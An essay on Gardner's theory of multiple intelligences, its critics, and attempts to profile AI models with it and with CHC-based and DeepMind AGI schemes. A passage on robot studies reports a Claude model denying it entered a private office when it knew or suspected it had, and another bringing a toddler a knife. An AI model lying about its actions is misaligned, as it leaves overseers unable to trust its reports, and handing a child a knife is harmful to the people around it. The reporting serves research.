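Gardner and Moran accuse Waterhouse of a naive view of science, in which only experiments count and a synthesis like Gardner's does not. They also say she confuses the intelligences with the smaller brain processes that make them up. Finding that two such processes are connected doesn't show that two intelligences are the same. This is a reasonable reply to some of her brain evidence, such as the links between the pathways for recognising objects and those for locating them, but it doesn't address correlations between the intelligences themselves.

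They suggest that those correlations could reflect how the intelligences interact in different profiles. Some people have a "searchlight" profile, with several intelligences of similar strength, and others have a "laser" profile, with one or two very strong ones. But searchlight profiles produce positive correlations only if some people's are high throughout and other people's are low throughout, which is the pattern that a general factor describes. A population of people with laser profiles would show weak or even negative correlations.

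Gardner and Moran also cite research by Mindy Kornhaber and colleagues on 41 schools that used practices inspired by the theory and reported benefits for their students. Waterhouse answers such evidence by arguing that a new method may work because teachers and students are excited about it. A music lesson may also help a child learn fractions because it is a good lesson, whether or not the theory is correct.

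In 2023 Waterhouse went further and called the theory a neuromyth, a widely accepted but unscientific claim about the brain. Gardner has said he never proposed it as a neurological theory. Waterhouse disputes this by quoting him, including his statement that each intelligence involves processes "carried out by dedicated neural networks". She thinks the idea was respectable in 1983, when many scientists believed the mind was made of separate modules, but that later research has superseded it. For example, a meta-analysis of more than 2,000 brain-imaging studies found that every brain region supports a variety of tasks.

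Supporters of the theory also cite imaging studies. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education*, by Branton Shearer, matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences and reports a good fit. Waterhouse objects that in one of these reviews the "unique" architecture of linguistic intelligence spans eight regions that together make up nearly the whole brain. She adds that a proper test would measure people's brains while they used each intelligence, rather than match old studies to a list, and she found no such study.

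Her criticism of the matching exercise is convincing, but calling the theory a "neuromyth" goes a little too far. Two abilities can share many brain regions and still be partly separate, as the specialised circuits reviewed by Hauptman and colleagues suggest. The psychologist Luc Rousseau wrote about Gardner's response in *"Neuromyths" and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*. According to Waterhouse, he considers the theory scientifically legitimate and reserves the word "myth" for the belief that students learn better when teaching matches their strongest intelligences.

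### Other theories of several abilities

Mental abilities can be distinct without being independent. Thurstone identified seven primary mental abilities, including number, verbal comprehension and spatial ability. Later researchers kept abilities like these but found that they correlated, so they placed a general factor above them. In such a hierarchy, a vocabulary score depends on a broad verbal ability, which correlates with other broad abilities.

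The American psychologist Robert Sternberg agrees with Gardner that people need more than traditional intelligence to succeed. According to Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences*, he proposes three intelligences (analytical, creative and practical) instead of eight or nine. Sternberg divides the mind by what people do with a problem, whereas Gardner divides it mainly by what the problem is about.

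### How separate processes produce a general factor

A general factor shows that people who score well on one test tend to score well on others, but it doesn't explain why. Spearman thought it reflected a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed or working memory. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that there need not be a single cause. He supposed that the mind has many elementary processes, or "bonds", and that each test draws on some of them. On this account, two tests correlate because they share bonds, as *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap between Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence* explains.

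Three processes and three tests are enough to show this. Each process in the table works either well (1) or badly (0), and every possible combination occurs in exactly one person. The processes are therefore unrelated, so knowing that someone's first process works well doesn't help predict how well the other two work. A test score is the sum of the values for the two processes that the test uses.

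| Person | Process 1 | Process 2 | Process 3 | Test X (1 + 2) | Test Y (2 + 3) | Test Z (1 + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, because each test draws on two processes and shares one of them with each of the other tests. A single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test reproduces these correlations perfectly (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). But the table contains no general ability, since no process enters into all three tests.

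With more bonds, Thomson's argument also works for the vocabulary, arithmetic, block-pattern and melody tests in the earlier invented example. Suppose there are 100 unrelated bonds, all equally important. Vocabulary and arithmetic each use 64 of them, and the other two tests use 36 each. If each test draws its bonds at random, vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 41. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, which is 41/64, or 0.64. Vocabulary and melody will share about 23 bonds, which gives 23/48, or 0.48, and block patterns and melody about 13, which gives 13/36, or 0.36. A single factor explained these same correlations earlier, so no one can tell from the correlations alone whether one ability or a hundred bonds produced them.

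Thomson's bonds are a mathematical device, and he didn't say what they were. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway give a more definite account in their process overlap theory. They distinguish processes that people use for one kind of content, such as words, from general executive processes that control attention and working memory. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, tests draw on the general processes more often than on the specific ones, whereas Thomson treated all bonds alike. A vocabulary test and a spatial puzzle may therefore share no specific process, but both require people to concentrate and ignore distractions.

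*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* also describes the theory's rule for how the processes combine. Within one kind of content, a strong process can make up for a weak one. For example, a reader who doesn't know a word may work it out from the grammar. But one general process can't make up for another. If someone has a 90% chance of keeping the rules of a puzzle in mind and a 50% chance of ignoring a tempting wrong answer, and the puzzle requires both, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. A perfect memory for the rules would raise it only to 50%. A weak general process therefore lowers scores on many different tests, which makes the scores correlate.

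On this account, the general factor is real as a summary of scores but isn't itself an ability. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes it as a composite. A country's cost of living is also a composite, which rises and falls and predicts how people will vote but isn't itself something people buy.

The theory has some experimental support. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people did worse on difficult pattern puzzles when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied their short-term memory for sounds or images. It also notes that the theory doesn't list exactly which executive functions are responsible. That leaves some room to fit the theory to results after the fact. A defender of general intelligence might also say that a small group of processes that limits performance on almost every test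 is close enough to a general ability to be called one.

Such processes are also a problem for Gardner's theory. Waterhouse argues that working memory, which correlates very strongly with the general factor, is probably the central entity whose discovery would make Gardner revise his theory. Under process overlap theory, there would be several such entities instead of one, but most of Gardner's domains would still depend on them.

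### What the human evidence settles

The evidence rules out the strong version of Gardner's theory, in which the intelligences are independent of one another. Verbal, spatial and mathematical abilities are correlated across people, and scores on at least some tests of naturalist intelligence correlate with them. These correlations don't rule out a separate mechanism for each ability. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but arms and legs are still separate limbs, and a person can lose one without losing the others. Similarly, a stroke can take away someone's language and leave their musical ability intact, even if the two abilities are correlated in the population.

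Uneven profiles are also compatible with a general factor. In the invented example, vocabulary and memory for melodies correlate at 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in seven people whose vocabulary is better than that of about 98% of the population will still be below average at remembering melodies. The general factor therefore justifies a guess about a person's untested ability but doesn't make testing it unnecessary.

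Researchers still don't know whether the general factor comes from a single mechanism, a few executive processes or many overlapping ones, and they can't find out from correlations alone. They also don't know how far abilities in music, movement and understanding oneself and others are independent of that factor. Answering the second question would require a large group of adults and reliable tests that both Gardner and his critics accept as fair, and they have not yet agreed on any.

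## Gardner's eight intelligences applied to machines

Gardner drew up his list to describe people. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024) also used it as a set of headings for describing other animals and "computational systems", by which they mainly meant language models such as ChatGPT and the robots those models can control.

They credited machines with six of the eight intelligences and were cautious only about the two personal ones, which concern understanding others and oneself. They wrote that these systems perform at least as well as people, even exceptional ones, in language, logic and mathematics. They added that properly designed programs can compose credible music, win at chess and Go, steer robots over rough ground, handle objects of different shapes, and sort plants, animals and groceries into kinds.

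A year earlier, Gardner had also been unsure about bodily intelligence. In a post on his website, Gardner (2023) called machine performance in language, logic, music and space "a trivial achievement", but thought that whether machines could have bodily and personal intelligence depended on how broadly one defines them. He asked, for instance, whether a robot would have to dance like Rudolf Nureyev and Margot Fonteyn, or inspire people as Martin Luther King did.

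The 2024 survey pools the achievements of many different programs, so the profile it gives may not describe any single one. Chess is also doubtful evidence of spatial intelligence. A human player has to picture the board several moves ahead, but Stockfish receives the position as a line of text and calculates, and it can't navigate a physical space. Chess is a domain, and a person and an engine may succeed in it by using different abilities.

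### The profile in late 2026

The essay contains no measurements, so a profile has to draw on other sources. For mathematics, one source is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 exceptionally difficult problems described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The American company OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved nearly all of these problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it, but Astra has also helped to solve long-standing open problems, whose answers nobody had.

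Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of bodily skill in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so a solution that works in only one room scores poorly.

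RoboColiseum, another simulated contest, compared four language models with programs made for robots. It scored spatial understanding separately from object handling. The results appear in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

The evidence for music is older. *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Pond and Fujinaga, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on music theory tasks with scores written in four text formats, so the models didn't have to process audio.

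The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes can serve as a partial proxy for self-knowledge. It is the number of questions a model answers wrongly, divided by the number it either answers wrongly or admits it doesn't know the answer to.

| Intelligence | Evidence | Source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts at tasks about professional documents (September 2026) | Artificial Analysis | Also requires reasoning |
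| Logical-mathematical | GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (September 2026) | OpenAI | Too easy to separate the best models |
| Musical | Three chatbots attempted music theory in text form (March 2025) | Pond and Fujinaga | Old models, no listening or playing |
| Spatial | Language models beat specialised robot programs at spatial understanding (October 2026) | 华尔街见闻 | No comparison with people |
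| Bodily-kinesthetic | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid (November 2026) | Artificial Analysis | No real body |
| Naturalist | Programs can recognise and group plants and animals (October 2024) | Gardner and colleagues | A judgment without a score |
| Interpersonal | Programs perform skilfully in diplomacy, sales and therapy exercises (October 2024) | Gardner and colleagues | A judgment without a score |
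| Intrapersonal | GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor (September 2026) | Artificial Analysis | Covers only the limits of knowledge |

The rows come from several systems and use different units, so they don't show that machines are three times as good at mathematics as at language. The language test counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion. A model that met each of ten criteria 89% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 31% of attempts (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31). An older result gives a better idea of how models compare with people. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), GPT-4, a model from 2023, surpassed the human average for creativity in generating language.

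The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. If a model fails to answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 92% means about 55 wrong answers and 5 admissions of ignorance, while a rate of 51% means about 31 and 29. A model could lower its rate by declining questions at random, but it would then lose correct answers too. Astra's accuracy rose by four points, which suggests that it declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. This is a useful but narrow kind of self-knowledge, because Gardner's intrapersonal intelligence also includes understanding one's own emotions.

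The gaps in the table fit a criticism in *Model Medicine* (2026), which uses Gardner's list to argue that the main benchmarks overwhelmingly test language and logic, and almost never the two personal intelligences. The paper compares this to a medical examination made up entirely of blood tests.

In the 2026 interview, Gardner says he would not take seriously any test that claims to measure a personal intelligence. He prefers the judgment of parents, teachers and others who know a child well. The nearest equivalent for a machine would be the opinion of people who have worked with it for a long time, but a model may be replaced before anyone has done so. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months.

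The list also has no row for synthesis, or combining large amounts of information in ways that make sense, which Gardner thinks machines do very well. In *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet*, Gardner (2026) recalls that his own theory was of little use when he wrote his autobiography, because his main strength was synthesis. He found almost no rigorous research on it, because synthesis takes too long for an ordinary experiment. Artificial Analysis comes closer to studying it with a benchmark of simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in the quality of its analysis but became worse at presentation, and an eight-row profile would miss both changes.

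### Behaviour and understanding

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a program can recount what happened before, state what it does and doesn't know, and describe how it would probably react to something. They doubt that these answers have the same status as a person's reflections on felt experience, since an actor can feign misery without being miserable. Crediting a machine with intrapersonal intelligence may therefore be a "category error", like asking how much the number seven weighs.

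In support, they cite the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows only English sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. The person follows English instructions to choose cards from a pile and hand them back, and those cards contain sensible answers in Chinese. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle claims that nothing in it does, because the person is only matching symbols.

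Many scholars disagree. Some accept that there is understanding but dispute where it is. It might, for example, belong to the person, the cards and the instructions together. Others think "understanding" just describes what something does when it responds appropriately, whether or not it has neurons or intentions. Still others see humans, too, as players in a language game.

The version of Searle's room with ready-made answers is a poor model of a modern machine. To add any two six-digit numbers by matching cards, the room would need 810 billion cards, whereas the rules for addition fit on one. Language models answer questions that nobody has asked before, so they can't be relying only on stored pairs of questions and answers. But this doesn't refute Searle, since a person could also follow complicated rules for producing Chinese without understanding a word.

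A more serious problem with the essay is inconsistency. The Chinese room argument is about language, so if it shows that good answers aren't enough for understanding, it counts first against linguistic intelligence. Yet Gardner and colleagues grant machines linguistic intelligence "without question" because of their performance. If performance is enough for language, they need a reason why it isn't enough for the personal intelligences. Gardner's definition doesn't provide one, because it covers solving problems and making things but not feeling.

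It is hard to find a reason to deny interpersonal intelligence to a machine that reads people as well as a person does. Someone who can reliably tell when a friend is upset, and why, understands people in Gardner's sense. A program that did this equally reliably with strangers would have solved the same problem, even if it felt no sympathy, since a swindler who understands people may feel none either.

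The charge of a category error is stronger for intrapersonal intelligence, because a machine may have no moods to understand. But *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which applies Gardner's list to language models, describes this intelligence more broadly, as self-monitoring and awareness of one's own limits, motivations and uncertainty. Much of this makes sense even for a machine without feelings, and testers can check it, for instance by asking a model which problems it will solve and then setting those problems. The charge therefore applies to only part of what Gardner included under intrapersonal intelligence.

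A model's reports about itself can't replace such checks. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in scenarios designed to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 simulations, the model Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected it had. A self-knowledge score based only on those denials would have been too low.

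It is also unclear what counts as the machine's "self". *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Tim Crane, summarises his view that a mind requires an organism with a point of view. A language model may be answering hundreds of thousands of people at once, and it is hard to see how that could be a single point of view. This is a good objection to treating the model as one person, but it matters less for measurement, because testers can take one conversation as the unit and check whether the reports in it are accurate.

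In his 2023 post, Gardner asked whether an intelligence consists of outputs alone, like those of the proverbial monkey that types Shakespeare, or of the meanings people convey to one another. The monkey is an unfair example of the first option because it succeeded by luck and won't produce a second play. People infer an ability from success on many new tasks, such as when the savant Harriet recognised an imitation of Haydn. A machine can pass or fail such a test without anyone settling what it is like to be the machine.

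### Whether the other intelligences need a body

Mia Keinanen, a former professional dancer and doctoral student of Gardner's, asks in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence* (2025) whether the other seven intelligences can exist without the bodily one. She argues that movement gave rise to thought and that no human mind thinks or communicates without a body. People learn a lot from little information by using their senses, whereas language models need enormous amounts of data. She also cites Moravec's paradox, that machines can solve difficult intellectual problems while their sensorimotor skills may be far below a child's.

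This is plausible as an account of how people become intelligent, but it conflicts with the mathematics row if it is a claim about what intelligence requires, since Astra solved nearly all of those problems without a body. Keinanen could reply that the model learned from texts by people who had bodies. That is true, but it shows only that somebody needed a body at some point, not that the machine needs its own.

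Moravec's paradox has more support. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models the same six everyday situations as written descriptions and as robot simulations. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions told it to use the handles. All four language models in that study were worse than a specialised program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

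How well a model can control a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained beforehand. Similarly, people don't consciously direct each muscle when they reach for a cup.

Newer models have also done better than the paradox suggests. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was impressive after five attempts. Astra's spatial skill first attracted attention when it made 3D computer models of objects such as a house and a car transmission. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite research in which it beat the best specialised models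 at handling objects, the opposite of the RoboColiseum result.

Keinanen writes that robot makers disagree about the same question. Boston Dynamics expects online data, video and computing power to be enough for general intelligence, while the Norwegian company 1X believes a machine has to learn by acting in the physical world. Astra's painting is slight evidence for the first view, because a model that learned largely from digital material could use an arm. One painting doesn't settle the matter, and a robot that has to carry a sleeping child must fail much less often than one that paints.

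### The six symptoms of intelligence

At the end of their essay, Gardner and colleagues propose another way to judge machines, without the list of eight intelligences. They borrow it from Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who founded Project Zero, Gardner's research group at Harvard. Goodman drew up "symptoms of the aesthetic" and counted something as artistic if it had most of them, which includes an epic poem but not a sales bill.

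There are six symptoms of intelligence, and a candidate may meet each one easily, possibly meet it, or fail it. The judge may also be unable to tell. For Stockfish and a current language model, reasonable verdicts would be:

| Symptom | Stockfish | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves problems it may face | Easily | Easily |
| Makes things that may benefit itself or its kind | Possibly: its analyses mainly benefit people | Possibly: its code can improve other models |
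| Communicates information vital to survival or thriving | Fails: it gives only moves and evaluations | Easily |
| Improves through practice, teaching or feedback | Possibly: developers improve it, but it doesn't learn from its games | Possibly: it learns in training, and later mainly from notes |
| Trains others of its kind | Possibly: another engine can learn from its evaluations | Easily: it can write lessons and training data |
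| Shows awareness or consciousness | No sign of it | Impossible to tell |

Several of these verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the wording. Stockfish solves chess problems, but only because people give them to it, and it gains nothing by winning. A strict judge could therefore decide that Stockfish lacks the first symptom, while a more generous judge could decide that even a pocket calculator has it.

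The last symptom, awareness, causes the most trouble. Developers can train a program to say that it is conscious, so in practice the symptom can't distinguish a conscious machine from one that only talks like one. The paper advises caution about such claims but includes awareness because it considers this the most impressive human capacity.

The method has the advantage of applying to animals, plants and machines alike, without requiring them to have anything like music or mathematics. But the table doesn't show that Stockfish plays chess better than any human, because the symptoms cover neither depth nor particular domains. The authors also intend the symptoms for whole species or types of system, and would hesitate to call one dog more intelligent than another. Someone choosing between two language models has to compare individual systems, so the symptoms will be of little help.

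### What remains of the eight criteria

Gardner's own criteria for an intelligence are harder to apply to a machine, which hasn't evolved or developed from infancy as humans have. In 2023, Gardner wrote that systems like ChatGPT haven't been through the million-plus years of evolution that shaped our species. Developers keep the versions that work best, but they choose them on purpose, and a new model can differ greatly from the last one. A machine therefore can't meet the evolutionary criterion in the sense that Gardner intended.

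A language model's training can partly stand in for a child's development. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites research which found that models of every size match human cognitive development most closely during one phase of training. For Gardner's purposes, researchers would also have to show that different abilities follow different paths during training, as speech and drawing do in children.

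Machines meet some of the other criteria almost too easily. Stockfish is a perfect example of a savant, but we learn little from this about how abilities are organised, because its developers designed it only to play chess. A human savant is informative because nobody designed one. Language models also easily meet the criterion of using a symbol system, since they turn everything they process into symbols. Gardner predicted in 2023 that these systems will be able to do anything that people can capture "in some kind of notation". If an ability has a symbol system, then, machines will probably master it, so this criterion no longer points only to a human intelligence.

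The search for core operations is more promising. Stockfish has obvious ones, such as looking ahead and evaluating positions. A language model is trained to predict text on every subject, but it may have developed separate mechanisms for music and mathematics, for example. Researchers could test for separate mechanisms by adapting Gardner's criterion of evidence from psychological experiments. If a second task about sounds disrupts a model's work on melodies but not on sentences, the model probably uses different mechanisms for melodies and sentences. Researchers could also disable parts of the network, as an equivalent of brain damage, and use correlations among models' test scores for the remaining criterion, psychometric evidence.

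A failure to meet the criteria would mean there is no independent reason to divide a machine's abilities into Gardner's eight intelligences, even if the machine can compose or calculate. The eight categories would still be convenient for comparing it with people, but its performance in seven of them might not be a good basis for predicting its performance in the eighth.

### What Gardner thinks AI makes optional

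Gardner has turned to what AI leaves for people to do. In *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence*, Gardner (2025) revisits five "minds" he had recommended for the future two decades earlier. Three are cognitive: mastering a discipline, synthesising, and creating. The other two are the respectful and ethical minds. He now considers AI superior to people at the three cognitive ones.

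In August 2026, Gardner told the education writer Rick Hess that these three kinds of thinking will become "optional" for people (*Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI*). He thinks children should still learn reading, writing, mathematics and basic coding in a school-like setting, but from about the age of ten should be free to pursue their own interests with the help of AI, other children and coaches. He doesn't want people to give up history or poetry, and expects them to do such things because they enjoy them, even if a machine is better.

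In his 2026 essay, Gardner writes that people "cannot and should not" leave respect and ethics to a machine, however clever it seems. His argument rests mainly on the "should not". In 2025 he conceded that a language model's guidance on an ethical dilemma is sometimes a good deal wiser than most other advice, but he wants people to remain responsible for the decision. That position could hold even if a machine scored perfectly on interpersonal intelligence. In Gardner's theory, intelligences are morally neutral, so a high score wouldn't make a machine or a person ethical.

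Gardner's proposal is less convincing on knowledge. He says that people still need to understand enough history to tell sound accounts from misleading ones, and that how much they need is an empirical question. They may need a lot, since someone who stopped studying history at ten would have trouble noticing that a fluent account of the French Revolution had left out the Terror. If so, a disciplined mind is less optional than he suggests, at least for anyone who has to check the machine's work.

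## Measuring machines against a map of human abilities

A profile built on Gardner's eight intelligences has to rely on scattered benchmarks and expert opinion, because there are no agreed tests for all eight. Psychologists have well-established tests for other lists of abilities, and some researchers now want to use such a list to describe machines. They argue mainly that people are the only known example of general intelligence, so the abilities psychology has found in people are the best guide to what a machine still lacks. A ready-made list also prevents developers from picking the domains in which their own system does well and calling the result general, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in an assessment of one such scheme.

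### The three levels of CHC theory

The best-known list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people accumulate. Fluid ability peaks at about twenty and then declines, while knowledge keeps growing. Cattell's student John Horn extended the pair to nine or ten broad abilities. John Carroll reanalysed 461 sets of test data and in 1993 published a hierarchy with a general factor at the top. Horn's and Carroll's broad abilities overlapped so much that other psychologists merged the two schemes.

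The lowest level of the merged theory contains more than eighty narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits or scanning a maze for the way out. The second level contains the broad abilities, such as visual processing and short-term memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the sixteen broad abilities in the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version. The third level contains only the general factor.

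Analysts find these levels by repeating factor analysis. The first analysis produces one factor for each group of closely correlated tests, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. These factors also correlate with each other, so a second analysis, of the factors, produces a more general factor.

Suppose every test has a loading of 0.8 on its broad ability, and every broad ability has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. Two tests of the same broad ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Two tests of different broad abilities share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.31. Tests of different broad abilities correlate because of the general factor, and tests of the same broad ability correlate more strongly because they also share that ability.

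The three psychologists never agreed about the top level. Carroll thought the evidence for a general factor was overwhelming, while Horn continued to reject the factor. Carroll also questioned whether the merged theory was needed at all. Most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time still follow the theory, at least implicitly, and a psychologist can report someone's broad abilities without deciding whether a general factor exists.

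### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this map into a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely used term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. McGrew is one of the paper's 33 authors.

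Their ten domains correspond to eleven of McGrew's sixteen broad abilities. They merged some abilities, such as two kinds of speed, and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. The five abilities they left out concern smell, touch and bodily movement. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

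| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | Count the r's in "raspberry" | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | Find the chance that one of several dice shows a six | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 | Discovering rules, adapting to feedback |
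| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | Sounds and images |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, mazes, some perception |
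| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | Name the colour of a picture as fast as possible | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and sums |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | |

The points come from smaller tests with stated pass marks. A model earns the two science points by getting the top mark in American advanced school examinations in two of physics, chemistry and biology. It earns all three writing points by scoring four out of six on the essay questions of a graduate school entrance examination, as long as it hasn't simply memorised essays.

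A third science would add nothing, and neither would a brilliant essay. The total therefore measures breadth at the level of a well-educated adult and ignores any depth beyond that. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the far harder FrontierMath problems couldn't have earned it a single point more. Speed has the same ceiling. According to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people, but it gets the same three points as GPT-4. (Adam Khoja is one of the authors of the definition.)

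GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from tests of sight, hearing or memory for images and sounds, on which GPT-4 had scored zero, and much of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning. The increase therefore partly reflects new abilities to process images and sound, but a reader who saw only the two totals might think that the newer model was simply twice as clever.

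GPT-5 was still weak at visual tasks. It scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, compared with 88.9% for the average person. An OpenAI model from May 2024 had scored only 43.8%, so Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close the gap. They thought long-term memory would take a breakthrough, because a model's training ends before people start using it, and it doesn't learn permanently from its conversations.

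### Capability contortions

A product can hide some of these weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for relying on a strength to make up for a serious weakness elsewhere. For example, developers often connect a language model to a search tool because the model's recall is unreliable.

One question in the retrieval tests is what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. Napoleon never fought in South Africa, and a model that doesn't detect the error may invent a battle. If the model searches first, it will probably find that there was no such campaign and answer correctly. But searching doesn't improve the model's own memory, so the mistake may return when the search tool is unavailable.

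Search also hides a model's lack of memory for experiences. It can find facts about Napoleon, but not what a user explained to the model last Tuesday, unless someone has saved the conversation. The authors accept that developers can also let a model search private documents, but regard looking things up in a database as a poor substitute for learning.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a large one also makes up for missing long-term memory. A programmer can give the model all of a project's code at the start of every session. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task builds up weeks of material.

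The distinction helps in finding out why a system fails, but it is less useful for deciding whether to use the system. A forgetful doctor with excellent notes may be safer than one who trusts a good memory. A hospital would want to know how well the doctor works with the notes, even though Hendrycks and colleagues are surely right that notes aren't a memory.

### Scores since 2025

The 57% total describes one model from 2025, not the state of AI at the end of 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses the scores from the original paper.

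A public argument in September 2026 could have prompted a new score. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", meaning GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also helped write the definition, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then turned from that definition to ten requirements from a bet, some well beyond ordinary human ability.

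Newer models can probably earn some of the missing points. GPT-5 lost all four points for invented facts, and Astra's hallucination rate is much lower than its predecessor's, though still 51%. In 2025, Khoja, who helped to design the test, gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

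### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that earlier schemes, among them that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. The authors, who wrote the paper at Google DeepMind, propose ten "faculties" instead. Eight are basic:

- Perception: taking in images, sounds and text
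- Generation: producing text, speech and movements
- Attention: concentrating on what matters
- Learning: acquiring knowledge and skills
- Memory: keeping and retrieving information
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- Metacognition: knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- Executive functions: planning, resisting an impulse, switching strategy

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, because each combines several of the basic ones. A person who calms an angry customer has to perceive the anger, remember what caused it and hold back a sharp reply.

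The list comes from laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. Its sources are therefore closer to Gardner's than to Carroll's, but it divides the mind by what the mind does with information instead of by the kind of information. It splits a pianist's skill with melodies among perception, memory, generation and other faculties. To support the point that the faculties overlap and work together, the paper cites Kovacs and Conway, whose process overlap theory explains the general factor by shared processes.

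Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some very hard. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed in each faculty. The result is a profile in percentiles, with no overall score. The paper shows three such profiles, all of imaginary systems.

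The comparison group would be adults with at least an upper secondary education, in proportions that represent the population. The aim is to sample widely but also to learn how a system will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire at school.

### Models with their tools

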